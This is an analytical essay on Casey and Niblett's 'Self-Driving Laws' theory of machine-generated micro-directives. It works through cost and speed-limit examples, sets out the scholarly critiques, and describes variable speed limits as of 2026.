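# "Self-Driving Laws" by Anthony J. Casey and Anthony Niblett: the 2016 article, its critics and its predictions

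## Rules, standards and the argument of the 2016 article

"Self-Driving Laws" is a short article by Anthony J. Casey and Anthony Niblett, legal scholars who use the tools of economics, published in the *University of Toronto Law Journal* in autumn 2016. Casey and Niblett predict that legislatures will eventually set only the objectives of a law, and that machines will turn those objectives into specific instructions for each person and revise the instructions as circumstances change. They compare this to a self-driving car, which takes a destination from its passenger and works out the steering and speed.

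Casey was then at the University of Chicago Law School and Niblett at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law. Niblett also had a business interest in the subject. Szilagyi (2022) notes in *Artificial Intelligence & the Machine-ation of the Rule of Law*, a doctoral thesis critical of this line of thought, that he had founded Blue J Legal with Benjamin Alarie and Albert Yoon. The Toronto start-up's software used past judgments to predict how a court would answer a tax question. In July 2016 Niblett told Etopia News (2016) that three of the Big Four accounting firms were trying the software.

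The same three founders wrote "Law in the Future", the introduction to the journal issue that carried the article. Alarie, Niblett and Yoon offer a "short and positive preview" of what big data and machine learning will do to law, and name three developments: self-driving law, the "legal singularity" and the democratization of law. Casey and Niblett's article takes up the first. "Legal singularity" is Alarie's term for a future in which anyone can immediately learn the legal consequences of an agreed set of facts, and he wrote a separate article about it. The setting was friendly to Casey and Niblett's article, since Niblett helped write the introduction that presented his own idea, and its three writers had a company in the same line of work.

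Casey and Niblett set out most of the theory in a longer paper, *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015), which they first circulated as a working paper dated 20 November 2015. They presented it at a conference in Paris in June 2016, and the *Indiana Law Journal* published the final version in 2017. Although the final version appeared after the short article, the longer paper existed in draft almost a year before the short article came out. Etopia News, in *Blue J Legal CEO Benjamin Alarie outlines company's expansion plans* (2016), credited the longer paper with the ideas that Blue J was trying to sell.

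### Two ways to write a law

A country that taxes its residents on their worldwide income has to define a resident. The legislature can say that anyone who spends 183 days or more in the country during the year is a resident. Lawyers call this a rule, meaning that lawmakers fix its content before anyone acts. The legislature can instead use a standard, saying that people are resident where the centre of their life lies, and leave officials and judges to decide after the year ends whether someone's house, family and work put that centre at home or abroad. Niblett gave Etopia News much the same example of a question that Blue J's method could handle, saying that legal residency in Canada revolves around a "center of vital interest test".

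The day count is easy to apply but often gives the wrong result. An engineer who comes for seven months to build a bridge, while her spouse and children stay abroad, becomes a resident. A company owner whose family, house and business are in the country avoids residency by leaving after day 182. Legal scholars call the first mistake overinclusion and the second underinclusion. A sensible official applying the centre-of-life test would probably classify both people correctly, but neither could be sure of that in advance, and two officials may read the same facts differently. The engineer has to pay an adviser, guess or turn the job down.

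Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, recast this familiar trade-off as a comparison of costs. A rule typically costs more to create because someone has to work out the answer beforehand. A standard tends to cost more to use because people find it harder to interpret when deciding what to do, and judges find it harder to apply to what people have done. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often people and judges use the law.

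Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 for each case, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 for each case. For *n* cases, the rule costs 1,000 + *n* and the standard costs 100 + 10*n*. Both cost 1,100 at 100 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. The standard is cheaper for 20 cases (300 against 1,020), but much more expensive for 1,000 (10,100 against 2,000). This is one reason why the deadline for a tax return is a date, while the duties of a company director, which reach court far less often, are expressed in phrases like "reasonable care".

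This calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in one case in twenty the day count gives the wrong answer where the standard would have given the right one, and that each such mistake costs 40. That adds 2 to the cost of every case under the rule, and the break-even point moves from 100 cases to about 129. If each mistake costs 200, the addition is 10 per case, and the crude rule costs more than the standard however many cases there are.

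Kaplow made two further points that matter for Casey and Niblett. First, when people can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than it would a standard whose content is decided only after they act. Second, how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions. The crudeness of the 183-day test comes from its simplicity and has little to do with its being fixed in advance. A legislature could in principle write a residence rule with four thousand clauses that weighs up houses, schools, spouses and bank accounts in every combination. But this would be expensive, because someone would have to work out the clauses and every taxpayer would then have to find the one that applies.

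### What cheap prediction and cheap communication change

Casey and Niblett's argument is that technology will push down both of these expenses. Predictive technology, meaning data and software that estimate what will result from an action in a given situation, lowers the cost of working out the clauses. Communication technology, meaning devices that tell people what the law requires in time for them to comply, lowers the cost of finding the right one. The invented figures can be stretched to show the effect:

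| Form of law | Cost to write | Cost per case | Total, 20 cases | Total, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1,000 | 1 | 1,020 | 2,000 |
| Standard | 100 | 10 | 300 | 10,100 |
| Detailed rule, written and looked up by people | 50,000 | 15 | 50,300 | 65,000 |
| Detailed rule, written and delivered by machine | 100 | 1 | 120 | 1,100 |

The argument holds only if both drafting and delivery become cheaper. If machines write the four thousand clauses for 100 but taxpayers still spend 15 each on looking them up, the standard is still cheaper however many cases arise. If delivery falls to 1 but drafting still costs 50,000, the detailed rule becomes cheaper than the standard only after about 5,500 cases, and on these costs alone it never becomes cheaper than the simple rule. When both costs fall, the detailed rule is the cheapest option from the first case, and it also avoids most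 of the simple rule's mistakes.

Casey and Niblett call the result a micro-directive, a specific instruction that a machine derives from a general legal objective for one person in one situation. *The Death of Rules and Standards* describes lawmakers enacting a complex goal, which machines translate into a "vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". When someone faces a legal choice, the machine picks the command that fits and sends it. A consultant with flats in two countries might ask in March how long she can stay, and learn that she becomes a resident if she is still there on 10 September. Her neighbour, whose children go to the local school, might learn that he is already a resident. Each answer is as clear as a day count but takes account of the facts a judge would have considered under the standard. Casey and Niblett therefore expect the old trade-off between rules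 and standards to disappear. They treat a more modest trend already under way, towards default rules (the terms that apply when people have not chosen their own) fitted to the individual, as a small part of this change.

The idea is somewhat loose because it has two versions. The first is a catalogue, which is in effect Kaplow's very detailed rule, because its content exists before anyone acts and someone could in principle print and check it. *Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett 2017) applies the idea to private agreements, and there the machine produces the instruction only at the moment of performance, from facts gathered since the parties signed. The image of the self-driving car fits this second version much better than it fits a catalogue.

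The source material for micro-directives can also differ. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, allows that a machine might derive them from existing legal standards as well as from legal goals. Blue J's software took the first approach, looking for patterns in past judgments. Niblett acknowledged that its confidence depended on how consistent those judgments were, and said that Canadian tax judgments were very consistent. When a legislature gives a machine a new objective, there is no such body of judgments to draw on.

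Cheaper computing need not lead to a new form of law. In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, John McGinnis starts from nearly the same premise but favours standards. The great drawback of a standard is that people cannot tell how a court will apply it. If software can predict this, the drawback shrinks, and the law keeps the advantage of growing case by case as judges meet new facts. In the invented figures, such software might cut the standard's cost per case from 10 to 2, which would raise the number of cases at which the simple rule becomes cheaper from 100 to 900. Blue J's product in 2016 looks more like evidence for McGinnis than for the death of standards, because it gave accountants a forecast of what a court would do without replacing the standard or the court.

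The most doubtful figure in the table is the 100 for writing a detailed law by machine. It holds only if the data exist and the legislature can say exactly what it wants, including how much of one good it would give up for another, which is hard even for a speed limit. The 1 per case is also optimistic, because a machine can tell the consultant when to leave only if it knows where she has been sleeping and where her family lives. In *Self-Driving Contracts*, published only a year after the article, Casey and Niblett list monitoring technology as a third requirement beside prediction and communication. They concede that public law will probably change more slowly than contracts, because people are warier of constant monitoring by the government, and they put the automation of public law "years from now". This concession affects the part of the cost argument that depends least on better software.

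### The car comparison

In the comparison, the legislature is the passenger and its objective is the destination. The micro-directives correspond to the car's choices of direction, speed and lane, and the changing facts of people's lives correspond to traffic, weather and roadworks, to which the car responds without asking the passenger. The legislature would not vote on the details of tax residence, just as a passenger does not tell the car when to brake. The instructions would change with the facts, without an amendment or a court's reinterpretation of the old text.

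The comparison works best for contracts. Two companies that sign a self-driving contract have agreed on its goal, and either could have refused to sign, so both fairly closely resemble passengers who chose their destination. In public law, the people who choose the goal are mostly not the people who have to follow the law. The engineer building the bridge did not pick the objective of the tax code and, as a foreigner, may not even have a vote. A passenger who dislikes the route can ask the car to stop and get out, whereas a citizen would have to emigrate or persuade a majority to choose another goal. Ordinary statutes also bind people who disagree with them, so this is not a special defect of self-driving law, but the image of a passenger choosing her destination makes it easy to forget.

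The word "driving" also overstates what the theory covers. A self-driving car steers itself, whereas a micro-directive is an instruction that a person can ignore. In their work on contracts, Casey and Niblett distinguished self-driving contracts from "smart contracts", which carry out their own terms automatically. A party to a self-driving contract who fails to follow the machine's directive is in breach, but a court still has to enforce the contract. Applied to public law, this means that the machine fills in the law's content but does not enforce it. The consultant who is still in the country on 10 September owes the tax, and if she refuses to pay, the state has to pursue her in the usual way.

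## How a self-driving law would work: the speed limit and the legislature's task

Casey and Niblett explain their idea with the speed limit. A legislature that wants people to travel safely and quickly can post a limit of sixty miles per hour. This limit is easy to read and enforce, but it is probably too low for someone who has driven the road for twenty years and is driving on a dry morning, and too high for a teenager driving through sleet at night.

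The legislature could instead tell everyone to drive reasonably. Montana tried this in the 1990s. John McGinnis writes in Law & Liberty that the change led to a great deal of litigation, and that the state's Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of their obligations. McGinnis suggests that an app could solve the problem by predicting what speed would legally count as reasonable, given the road surface, the weather and the time of day. But a judge could still disagree with the app's forecast.

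In the third form, the limit a machine calculates is itself the law. The legislature states only its goal, and the machine works out a limit for each driver and shows it on the dashboard. The limit changes with the conditions without any change to the statute. Casey and Niblett imagine a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m.

Eliot quotes this example at length and credits it to the 2016 article, but Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, places it on page 1404 of *The Death of Rules and Standards*. Eliot probably swapped the two works' reference numbers, because Eliot cites the longer paper for the passages that describe law as "self-driving". If so, those passages come from the 2016 article and the speed limit example from the longer paper.

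### From the objective to the dashboard

Once the legislature has stated its objective, the system needs data. Robinson mentions the weather, the time of day and the driver's history. Insurers were already collecting some of this. *Self-Driving Contracts* describes devices, by then nearly a decade old, that record when, how far and how fast a customer drives and how she brakes. The insurer used the data to adjust her premium later. A more advanced contract would give her instructions for reducing the risk while she was driving, and Casey and Niblett thought the remaining technical steps were small.

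Next the system predicts the driver's risk of a crash at different speeds, including how much it would rise if she drove at sixty instead of fifty. Her own record is of limited help because crashes are rare. Twelve years without one could reflect either skill or luck, so the prediction has to rest largely on what happened to similar drivers.

The system then sends the limit. Eliot lists several ways this could fail: a new directive may arrive late, so people keep obeying the old one; two directives may conflict; or someone may send a fake. Eliot proposes remedies such as authentication, but enforcing a speed limit also requires proof of what the limit was, so if the police stop the driver at 3:30, someone has to establish what her dashboard showed at 3:27.

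Finally, the system uses the results to revise its predictive model, for example by raising limits generally after cars become safer. Even without revision, a fixed model can lower the limit when it starts to rain. Robinson points out that a legislature could freeze the model and still have limits that respond to conditions in this way. The law would be more certain in the short term, but lawmakers would have to replace the model periodically as it became inaccurate.

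Casey and Niblett accept that frequent changes have drawbacks. In a passage of the longer paper that Robinson quotes, they write that changes in the law create winners and losers, and that uncertainty may discourage people from investing. They answer that a smart machine can include these drawbacks in its calculation. That seems plausible for a driver, who loses little when her limit drops by five miles per hour. A haulage company that has bought lorries and promised delivery times based on the old limits could lose much more, and the machine would need information about those promises.

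The number of limits grows quickly as the law takes more factors into account. Robinson takes 24 hours of the day, three kinds of weather, five types of road and three grades of driver history, which gives 24 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 1,080 limits. A government could still print these in a booklet. If the law used minutes instead of hours and added fifty levels of driving experience, there would be 3,240,000 limits. Robinson thinks this kind of law differs in degree from one that sets five limits for five types of road, but that at some point a law becomes so fine-grained that it deserves its own category.

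### A worked example

An invented formula shows what the legislature would have to supply. Suppose the machine chooses the speed *v*, in kilometres per hour, that makes this sum as small as possible:

*a*/*v* + *b*·*v*²

The first term is the cost of time spent travelling, which falls as people drive faster. The second is the cost of crashes, which rises with speed. The number *a* is the weight on travel time and *b* is the weight on crash risk. The weight *b* depends on how dangerous it is to drive at a given speed, which the machine estimates, and how bad the legislature considers a crash to be.

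At the best speed, going slightly faster saves exactly as much in time as it adds in crashes. In calculus terms, the derivative of the sum is zero:

−*a*/*v*² + 2*b*·*v* = 0, so *v*³ = *a*/(2*b*)

The best speed is therefore the cube root of *a*/(2*b*). The table gives the result for a few values.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 2,000,000 | 1 | 100 km/h |
| Rain doubles the danger | 2,000,000 | 2 | about 79 km/h |
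| Dry road, legislature doubles the weight on time | 4,000,000 | 1 | about 126 km/h |
| Rain, with the doubled weight on time | 4,000,000 | 2 | 100 km/h |

The machine lowers the limit from 100 to 79 because it has measured the effect of rain, and if the measurement is wrong, crash records should eventually show the error. With the same road, car and driver, the limit rises from 100 to 126 only because legislators decided that people's time should count for twice as much, and crash records cannot show whether that decision was right.

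In the last row, the two changes cancel out. A driver sees a limit of 100 on a wet road, the same as she used to see on a dry one, although the crash term is now twice as large. She would need to see the weights, which the dashboard doesn't show, to tell how much of her limit comes from the weather and how much from a vote.

The formula also gives reason to doubt the decimal in 51.2. Near that speed, changing the limit by 0.1 mph corresponds to changing the ratio of *a* to *b* by about 0.6%, and legislators are unlikely to know their own values that precisely. For example, they may be unable to decide whether an hour of travel is worth $10 or $15, and a limit of 100 km/h at the lower value would be about 114 km/h at the higher one.

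### What the legislature has to decide

"Human policy makers will still play a crucial role," Casey and Niblett write, in a passage quoted by Eliot that probably comes from the 2016 article. People choose the policy objective, and the self-driving law calculates the best way to achieve it, as the car calculates the route. In the worked example, choosing the objective means fixing *a* and the part of *b* that expresses how much a crash matters. That is harder than naming a destination, because it requires people to decide how many hours saved would justify an injury. Legislators who vote for a sixty-mile limit also make such a trade, but they never have to write it down, so they can vote for the same limit for different reasons, such as saving fuel or saving lives.

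The objective can also be a cap. In Robinson's version of the speed example, the legislature tells the machine to keep road deaths below a certain number. A cap seems easier to debate than a pair of weights, but it is incomplete, since a speed limit of zero would satisfy it. The legislature has to add a second goal, for instance that people should be able to travel as fast as the cap allows.

Even then, the ceiling and the weights can lead to quite different laws. Suppose that deaths rise in proportion to the number of cars and to the square of their speed, and that both methods set a limit of 100 km/h for today's traffic. If traffic doubles, the limit has to fall to about 71 to keep deaths under the ceiling. Under the weights, the total time spent travelling and the total harm from crashes both double at any given speed, so the best speed remains 100 and twice as many people die. Both machines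 have followed their instructions correctly, and the limits differ because only the second legislature accepted more deaths in exchange for more travel.

The ceiling also leaves open whose speed the machine should cut. It could slow everyone a little or slow inexperienced drivers a lot. Robinson describes a related proposal by Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat, two scholars of private law, for a personal standard of negligence. It could allow a young person to drive faster than an elderly one because the young person reacts more quickly, so the two might create the same risk at different speeds. In the worked example, a driver who is twice as dangerous as another would have to slow from 100 to 71 to create the same risk, but the weighted formula lets her drive at 79. Someone also has to choose between these results, and if the legislature does not, whoever writes the software will.

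### The surgeon, the judge and the lawyer

Casey and Niblett also apply the idea to medicine. In their example, a doctor considering an operation receives a machine's prediction of how the patient is likely to do with and without it, along with a warning that surgery is unwise and would be negligent. Under today's law, a court would usually decide whether the operation was negligent after something had gone wrong. Under a self-driving law, the legislature would set the goal and would have to specify how to weigh a longer life against pain, disability and expense.

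Casey and Niblett also use this example to describe a "far more dystopian vision" in which the equipment for the operation switches itself off, so the doctor can no longer disobey the instruction and defend the decision in court. The equivalent in a car would be a device that holds it to the speed limit whatever the driver does. Casey and Niblett want people to deal with the consequences for morality, privacy and autonomy before micro-directives arrive.

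Judges would lose a large part of their present work. In the abstract of *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett write that law will adapt to new situations "without further legislative or judicial action". Courts would no longer have to decide what counted as reasonable driving in wet weather, although someone would still have to hear cases in which drivers ignored their limits or disputed the data behind them. Regulators would lose work too, since Casey and Niblett expect technology to fill gaps in public law that government bodies fill now. Eliot goes further and has AI approve directives, reconcile them with existing ones and suspend them when necessary, which would leave human regulators with little to do except supervise.

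The change could begin with legal advice, without any action by a legislature. According to Robinson, the longer paper describes a future in which software gives more accurate legal advice than lawyers do. If enough hospitals or companies rely on it, consulting it becomes normal practice, and a court may then treat failing to consult it, or departing far from its advice, as unreasonable in itself. A surgeon could end up bound by a program that no legislature voted on. This route seems easier than the official one because it needs no new statute and no agreement on weights. But it bypasses the legislature, whose choice of the goal was supposed to make self-driving law democratic.

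### What would count as success

Casey and Niblett give no date for any of this beyond their remark in 2017 that automated public law was years away. Without a deadline, their prediction is hard to refute, but we can check which parts have happened. In 2020 Eliot judged that most legal computing was still at the level of word processing and online documents, and called micro-directives impractical at that level.

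Some parts need a demanding definition, or old laws will pass the test. Updating is the clearest case. The United States linked its income tax brackets to inflation in a 1981 act, an example that Eliot takes from McGinnis and Steven Wasick, so Congress no longer had to revise the brackets merely because prices had risen. That law updates itself, but it uses a fixed formula and predicts nothing about the taxpayer. Casey and Niblett's claim that the new laws will be better calibrated and less biased is harder still to test, because calibration only has a meaning once someone has stated the objective. The remaining claims give five predictions:

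1. **Accurate prediction.** Software will predict legal outcomes more accurately than lawyers do, in cases it has not seen before.
2. **Delivery in real time.** People will learn what the law requires of them in their situation before they act, without having to look it up or ask a lawyer.
3. **Personal content.** Two people in the same place at the same time will have different legal duties because of data about them, as with the experienced driver's 51.2 miles per hour.
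4. **Updating without new enactment.** The content of a law will change as a machine revises its predictions, with no vote, new regulation or court decision.
5. **Stated objectives.** Legislatures will enact goals and leave the specific commands to machines. A machine cannot calculate a limit until someone has settled the trade-offs between those goals, so legislatures will have to state the trade-offs too.

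## Replies from legal scholars and the authors' later work, 2016 to 2025

In July 2016, before the article appeared, *The Economist* published "If computers wrote laws" in a supplement called "The World If". Etopia News, which interviewed Niblett about the piece, traced the idea to the companion paper, *The Death of Rules and Standards*. By its account, *The Economist* described micro-directives that algorithms derive from existing case law, with Blue J as the example. That description fits Blue J's software better than it fits the theory, in which the legislature sets the objective. The software drew on 600 past decisions about whether a worker was an employee or an independent contractor, and Etopia News gave its accuracy as 95%. Niblett called it a "legal research tool" and said that judges and lawyers were not yet worried about it replacing them.

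Legal scholars seem to have replied mostly to the companion paper or to Alarie's legal singularity, and seldom to the 2016 article itself. This matters because an objection to predicting what courts will decide may not apply to software that pursues a goal set by a legislature.

### The authors' next steps

Casey and Niblett turned first to contracts, building on both earlier papers. In the extreme case, the parties to a self-driving contract agree only on the outcome they want and how to share the gain, and the machine works out everything else when the time comes to perform. No such contract existed in 2017, but they counted automatically adjusted prices, like Uber's surge pricing, as an early form. They expected public law to follow more slowly.

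Casey and Niblett thought the central legal problem would be who supplies the software. Arbitrators, insurers and platforms such as Airbnb might compete to supply it. The problem looks worse in public law, because a driver cannot choose whose model sets her speed limit, while a company that dislikes its supplier can often find another. They also rejected the idea that courts should refuse to enforce terms that a machine fills in later. They wrote that courts already enforce standards that a judge fills in later, as well as terms in hundred-page contracts that nobody reads. That is true, but unread terms are a poor example of consent.

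Two years later Casey and Niblett returned to public law in *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, citing both the article and the companion paper. They reduced the subject to the questions of how lawmakers set the objective and how people learn what the law requires of them. Ordinary law lets legislators avoid the first question, because they can set a limit of 55 miles per hour without saying what it is for, but a program needs the goals and their weights before it runs. They referred readers to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, for the perverse results of badly stated goals.

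This is more cautious than the image of a passenger naming a destination. It also makes the prediction less likely to come true, because self-driving law now depends on legislators agreeing about things they often have good political reasons to leave vague. Casey and Niblett thought administrative agencies were more likely than legislatures to produce such law. That might avoid deadlock among legislators, but it would give voters less influence over the choice of weights.

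Casey and Niblett's example of an early micro-directive is the smart traffic light, which responds to traffic. They compare a yield sign to a standard and a stop sign to a clunky rule, and treat the smart light as a step towards personal instructions. But everyone waiting at the light sees the same colour, because the instruction is based on the junction and the moment and takes no account of who is driving.

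In 2021 Casey and Niblett applied micro-directives to merger review, in which a competition authority decides whether two companies may combine. The same year their allies Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat made their fullest case in the book *Personalized Law*. Ben-Shahar and Porat had already argued for personal standards of negligence. In theory a court asks what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, but they pointed out that in practice it takes much less account of the individual. They compared personal safety standards to personalized medicine, which can save patients who would die under a uniform treatment. Their case supports only part of self-driving law, because a legislature could personalize a law without letting a machine change it, for example by setting a lower speed limit for new drivers.

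### Learning from the past

*The Law and Big Data* (Devins, Felin and colleagues, 2017) was the earliest detailed attack. It was written by a lawyer in a federal public defender's office, a professor of strategy, a systems biologist and a professor of finance, and it replies to the 2015 draft of the companion paper. Their main argument is that an algorithm works within a frame that someone has given it, while law keeps changing its own. By "frame" they mean the set of facts and values that count as relevant to a decision. American law once protected slavery, then abolished it, then allowed segregation under the doctrine of "separate but equal", which the Supreme Court rejected for schools in 1954. A system trained on cases decided before 1954 would have kept recommending segregation.

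A system will also neglect things that matter if they can't be measured, much as teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. People then adapt to the system's decisions, and their new behaviour becomes the data for the next round. For example, a system that sets speed limits might record crashes well but miss the fear of people walking beside the road. If they stop walking there, the drop in injuries will look like a success.

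Casey and Niblett can answer the segregation example by saying that changing the frame is the legislature's job. A legislature can set a new objective that breaks with the past, which a forecast of judicial decisions cannot do, so the example is a stronger objection to Blue J's method than to self-driving law. But legislatures had kept school segregation in place, and a court ended it after families sued. If courts no longer interpret general standards, it becomes much harder to change the frame through a lawsuit.

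The companion paper also suggests that lawmakers who cannot state a goal in terms of consequences could give the machine examples of conduct they consider immoral and let it find other conduct of the same kind. Devins and colleagues object that this assumes away the problem. Two legislators may agree on fifty examples and still disagree about the fifty-first, and the software will then settle their disagreement without either having voted on it.

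Their best historical evidence is the United States Federal Sentencing Guidelines, a table that set a range of sentences based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. Congress wanted uniformity, but the result depended on facts that prosecutors largely controlled, so power shifted from judges to prosecutors. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Because people wrote the table, its history is weak evidence about machine learning. It is better evidence that a binding formula shifts power to whoever supplies the inputs. For a speed limit, that would be the people who run the sensors and keep the driving records.

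The paper's claim that software cannot cope with novelty has held up worst. Devins and colleagues quote the old objection that a computer can only do what we know how to order it to do, but current AI models regularly solve problems that nobody told them how to solve. The paper's point about authority still holds, since even a machine that could invent a better frame for the law would need someone's permission to adopt it.

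Eliot's worry about brittleness is more practical. Engineers can make late, conflicting or forged directives rarer but cannot rule them out, so legislators or courts would have to decide who bears the loss when someone obeys one. Excusing a driver who followed an outdated limit seems fair and would usually do little harm. Excusing a surgeon is harder to justify, because the injured patient then goes uncompensated unless the hospital, the software company or the state pays.

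### Reasons and the people who give them

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, criticizes the companion paper's promise of "all of the benefits of both rules and standards without the costs of either". He sees law as partly a practice in which responsible people give each other reasons in language. He imagines a camera that catches a car running a red light and a system that takes the fine from the owner's bank account, with no appeal. No official's prejudice affects the result, but the owner has nobody to argue with, and responsibility has only moved from judges and police officers to programmers.

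Pasquale thinks enthusiasts for automation have too narrow an idea of the rule of law. They think of it as clear norms that exist before anyone applies them, which software can supply, and leave out an American tradition that also asks for fair procedure, a reasoned link between legal sources and the decision, and review by a court. To show what happens without these, he cites the grid of fixed factors that the United States introduced for disability benefits. The grid could have been the first step towards automatic decisions, but officials soon needed discretion again to deal with the variety of sick and disabled claimants.

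A micro-directive is less severe than the imagined fine because it arrives before the person acts, and a court can still hear a dispute afterwards. An ordinary 60 sign also gives no reasons, but a driver who contests it can compare her treatment with that of everyone else on the road, because they all have the same limit. If her limit was 51.2 and her neighbour's was 56, she needs someone who can explain the gap and a court with the power to correct it.

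A legislature could provide both a machine-made directive and a hearing for those who want one, but the hearings would add to the cost. Suppose a directive costs 1 per case and a standard costs 10. If one person in fifty demands a hearing and each hearing costs 200, the hearings add 4 to the average case, and the directive is still cheaper at 5. If one in twenty does, the directive's average cost rises to 11, and the standard is slightly cheaper. Pasquale prefers software that assists lawyers and officials to software that replaces them. On figures like these, the choice between the two depends a good deal on how often people ask for a hearing.

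### Predictability and equal treatment

Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, criticizes the idea of the legal singularity. He grants, for the sake of argument, that software will one day predict every legal outcome perfectly, and asks what would be lost. He distinguishes a weak and a strong reason for wanting law to be predictable. The weak reason, which he traces to Hobbes, is that people can plan if they know what will happen to them. The strong reason, from Locke, is that a government will find it harder to rule arbitrarily if it must announce its laws in terms people can understand and challenge. A program that gives perfect answers but whose workings nobody can follow satisfies only the weak reason.

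This also applies to self-driving law, although such a law could be easier to contest than an ordinary one in one respect. If a legislature publishes the weights it gives to travel time and injuries, voters can attack them, which they cannot do when the purpose of a 55-mph limit is unstated. But a driver whose limit has fallen from 60 to 51 still cannot tell from the published weights whether the cause was the rain, her record or an error in the data.

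Weber's other principle is universality, which holds that what people have in common matters more to the law than their differences. He fears that a system that treats everyone as a unique collection of data points would make the idea of universal rights unintelligible. Devins and colleagues make a similar point when they call "personalized law" an oxymoron, on the grounds that regular law is simple and the same for everyone.

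One possible reply is that a formula applied to every driver is universal in the same sense as an income tax schedule. People pay very different amounts under a single schedule, but few would say that this places them under different laws. I think the comparison holds only while the formula uses a few facts that people recognize as relevant, as income is to tax. With thousands of inputs, no two people may have the same combination, and knowing that the same formula applies to everyone would do little to reassure them.

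### What people and governments must do for themselves

In *The Death of Law?* (2021), Endicott and Yeung respond to both the article and the companion paper. They quote the article's description of a citizen who no longer has to judge whether her conduct is reasonable: "She follows a simple directive that is optimized for her situation." Like Weber, they assume that the technology works, so their criticism would still apply if the software improved.

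Their first principle, private agency, requires the state to let people order certain important parts of their own lives. They test it on a proposal by Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz that when people die without a will, software should infer from their data how they would have wanted to leave their property. Endicott and Yeung object that a will is an act, not evidence of preferences. If a machine sends your uncle a present because your data suggest that you like him, you have done nothing he could thank you for. They extend the idea to marriage, imagining two people who learn from their phones that they are now husband and wife because of a reliable prediction that they would be happy.

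The second principle, public agency, requires public bodies to act for reasons and answer for what they do. Endicott and Yeung imagine an overloaded tribunal with two ways to clear its backlog. It could appoint newly qualified solicitors, who will sometimes decide differently from the senior members, or adopt a machine that predicts the senior members' decisions perfectly. Endicott and Yeung prefer the solicitors because the solicitors would hear arguments and judge them, whereas the machine would only simulate judgment.

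This argument and Pasquale's predate language models that can read both sides' submissions and write a reasoned decision. These models make the contrast between weighing arguments and matching patterns less sharp. But the losing party cannot tell from a well-written judgment who is responsible for it, and a senior judge who signs hundreds of them unread has not really taken responsibility.

Endicott and Yeung concede more than their title suggests, accepting machine-assessed driving tests, alcohol limits that depend on how impaired each driver is, and smart traffic lights. A reliable personal alcohol limit could avoid both the errors of a uniform limit and the police discretion that comes with a vague ban on dangerous impairment. But they insist on a uniform voting age, even though people mature at different rates, because it expresses citizens' equal standing.

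The personal speed limit falls somewhere between their examples of the traffic light and the tribunal. They accept the traffic light because it raises no issue of justice, so no official needs to answer for which lane has green. Deciding how many injuries to accept for faster travel does raise one, as does deciding whether to slow everyone or only the riskiest drivers. On their principles, a public body would have to make and defend those choices, after which a machine could presumably calculate each driver's limit. Casey and Niblett had asked lawmakers for nearly the same thing in 2019. The two sides disagree much more about replacing courts.

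Casey and Niblett's general defence is that the companion paper's analysis "is positive rather than normative", meaning that they predict the death of rules and standards without recommending it. Endicott and Yeung quote this but detect "evident relish" in the prediction. The objections are still relevant, because if enough voters and judges share them, they are also reasons to expect the prediction to fail.

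### How law looks at people

In 2025, Zódi and Bódig examined whether code will displace law, a question that was still open. Lucy (2022) had already predicted in *The Death of Law* that modern law's practice of judging people without regard to most of their differences would disappear before 2061. For example, English law holds a driver who causes a crash to the standard of a reasonably competent driver and allows few excuses. He cannot escape liability by showing that he had flu, had slept badly and was going through a divorce, or that he is a bad driver.

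Ben-Shahar and Porat see this as a failure of accuracy, while Lucy considers it a historical achievement, or at least a defining feature of modern law. In feudal England, a person's rights and duties depended on whether he was a baron, a knight, a serf or a member of the clergy, and people were usually born into their rank and kept it for life. Modern law replaced these ranks with general standards for people it presumes are equally able to follow them.

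Lucy expects technological management to replace law. He takes the term from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, and it means designing products and places so that people cannot do what is forbidden. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit is one example. This is closer to Casey and Niblett's "dystopian vision" than to an ordinary micro-directive, which a driver can disobey, so Lucy's account of how law will die applies only partly to self-driving law.

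His comparison with feudal ranks applies more directly, because a micro-directive does give different people different duties. Feudal rank was fixed, whereas a driver whose limit is low after two crashes can earn a higher one by driving carefully. But if the model also lowers her limit because of something she cannot alter, such as her age or the neighbourhood where she grew up, careful driving will not remove that part of the reduction.

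## What governments and firms had built by December 2026

By December 2026 no public authority appears to have given each driver a separate speed limit, like the 51.2 miles per hour in Casey and Niblett's example. Road authorities had limits that changed by the minute, and most new cars in Europe could show the driver the current limit. A few American courts could order devices that keep a convicted driver from exceeding it.

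### Speed limits that change by themselves

The speed limit on many English motorways depends on the traffic. Highways England's *Variable speed limits* explains that the company, since renamed National Highways, lowers limits for congestion, roadworks, incidents and bad weather, and shows the new number in a red circle above the road. Anyone who drives faster breaks the law, and the government doesn't have to make a new regulation each time the limit changes. National Highways' consultation report on a planned scheme for the A1(M) describes regulations that would forbid driving faster than whatever speed the signs display. Self-driving law would need a similar provision to make a machine's output binding, and English law has had such provisions for years.

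English enforcement cameras also photograph the sign as the car passes, which gives the police a practical way to prove what the limit was at 3:27. The police wait a minimum time after each change before they enforce the new limit. Drivers are less likely to learn why the limit fell. Highways England says that it need not justify a lowered limit for the police to enforce it, and that it would probably refuse freedom of information requests for its records of past settings. Pasquale's objection to law without reasons applies here, although a driver does know that the cars around her have the same limit.

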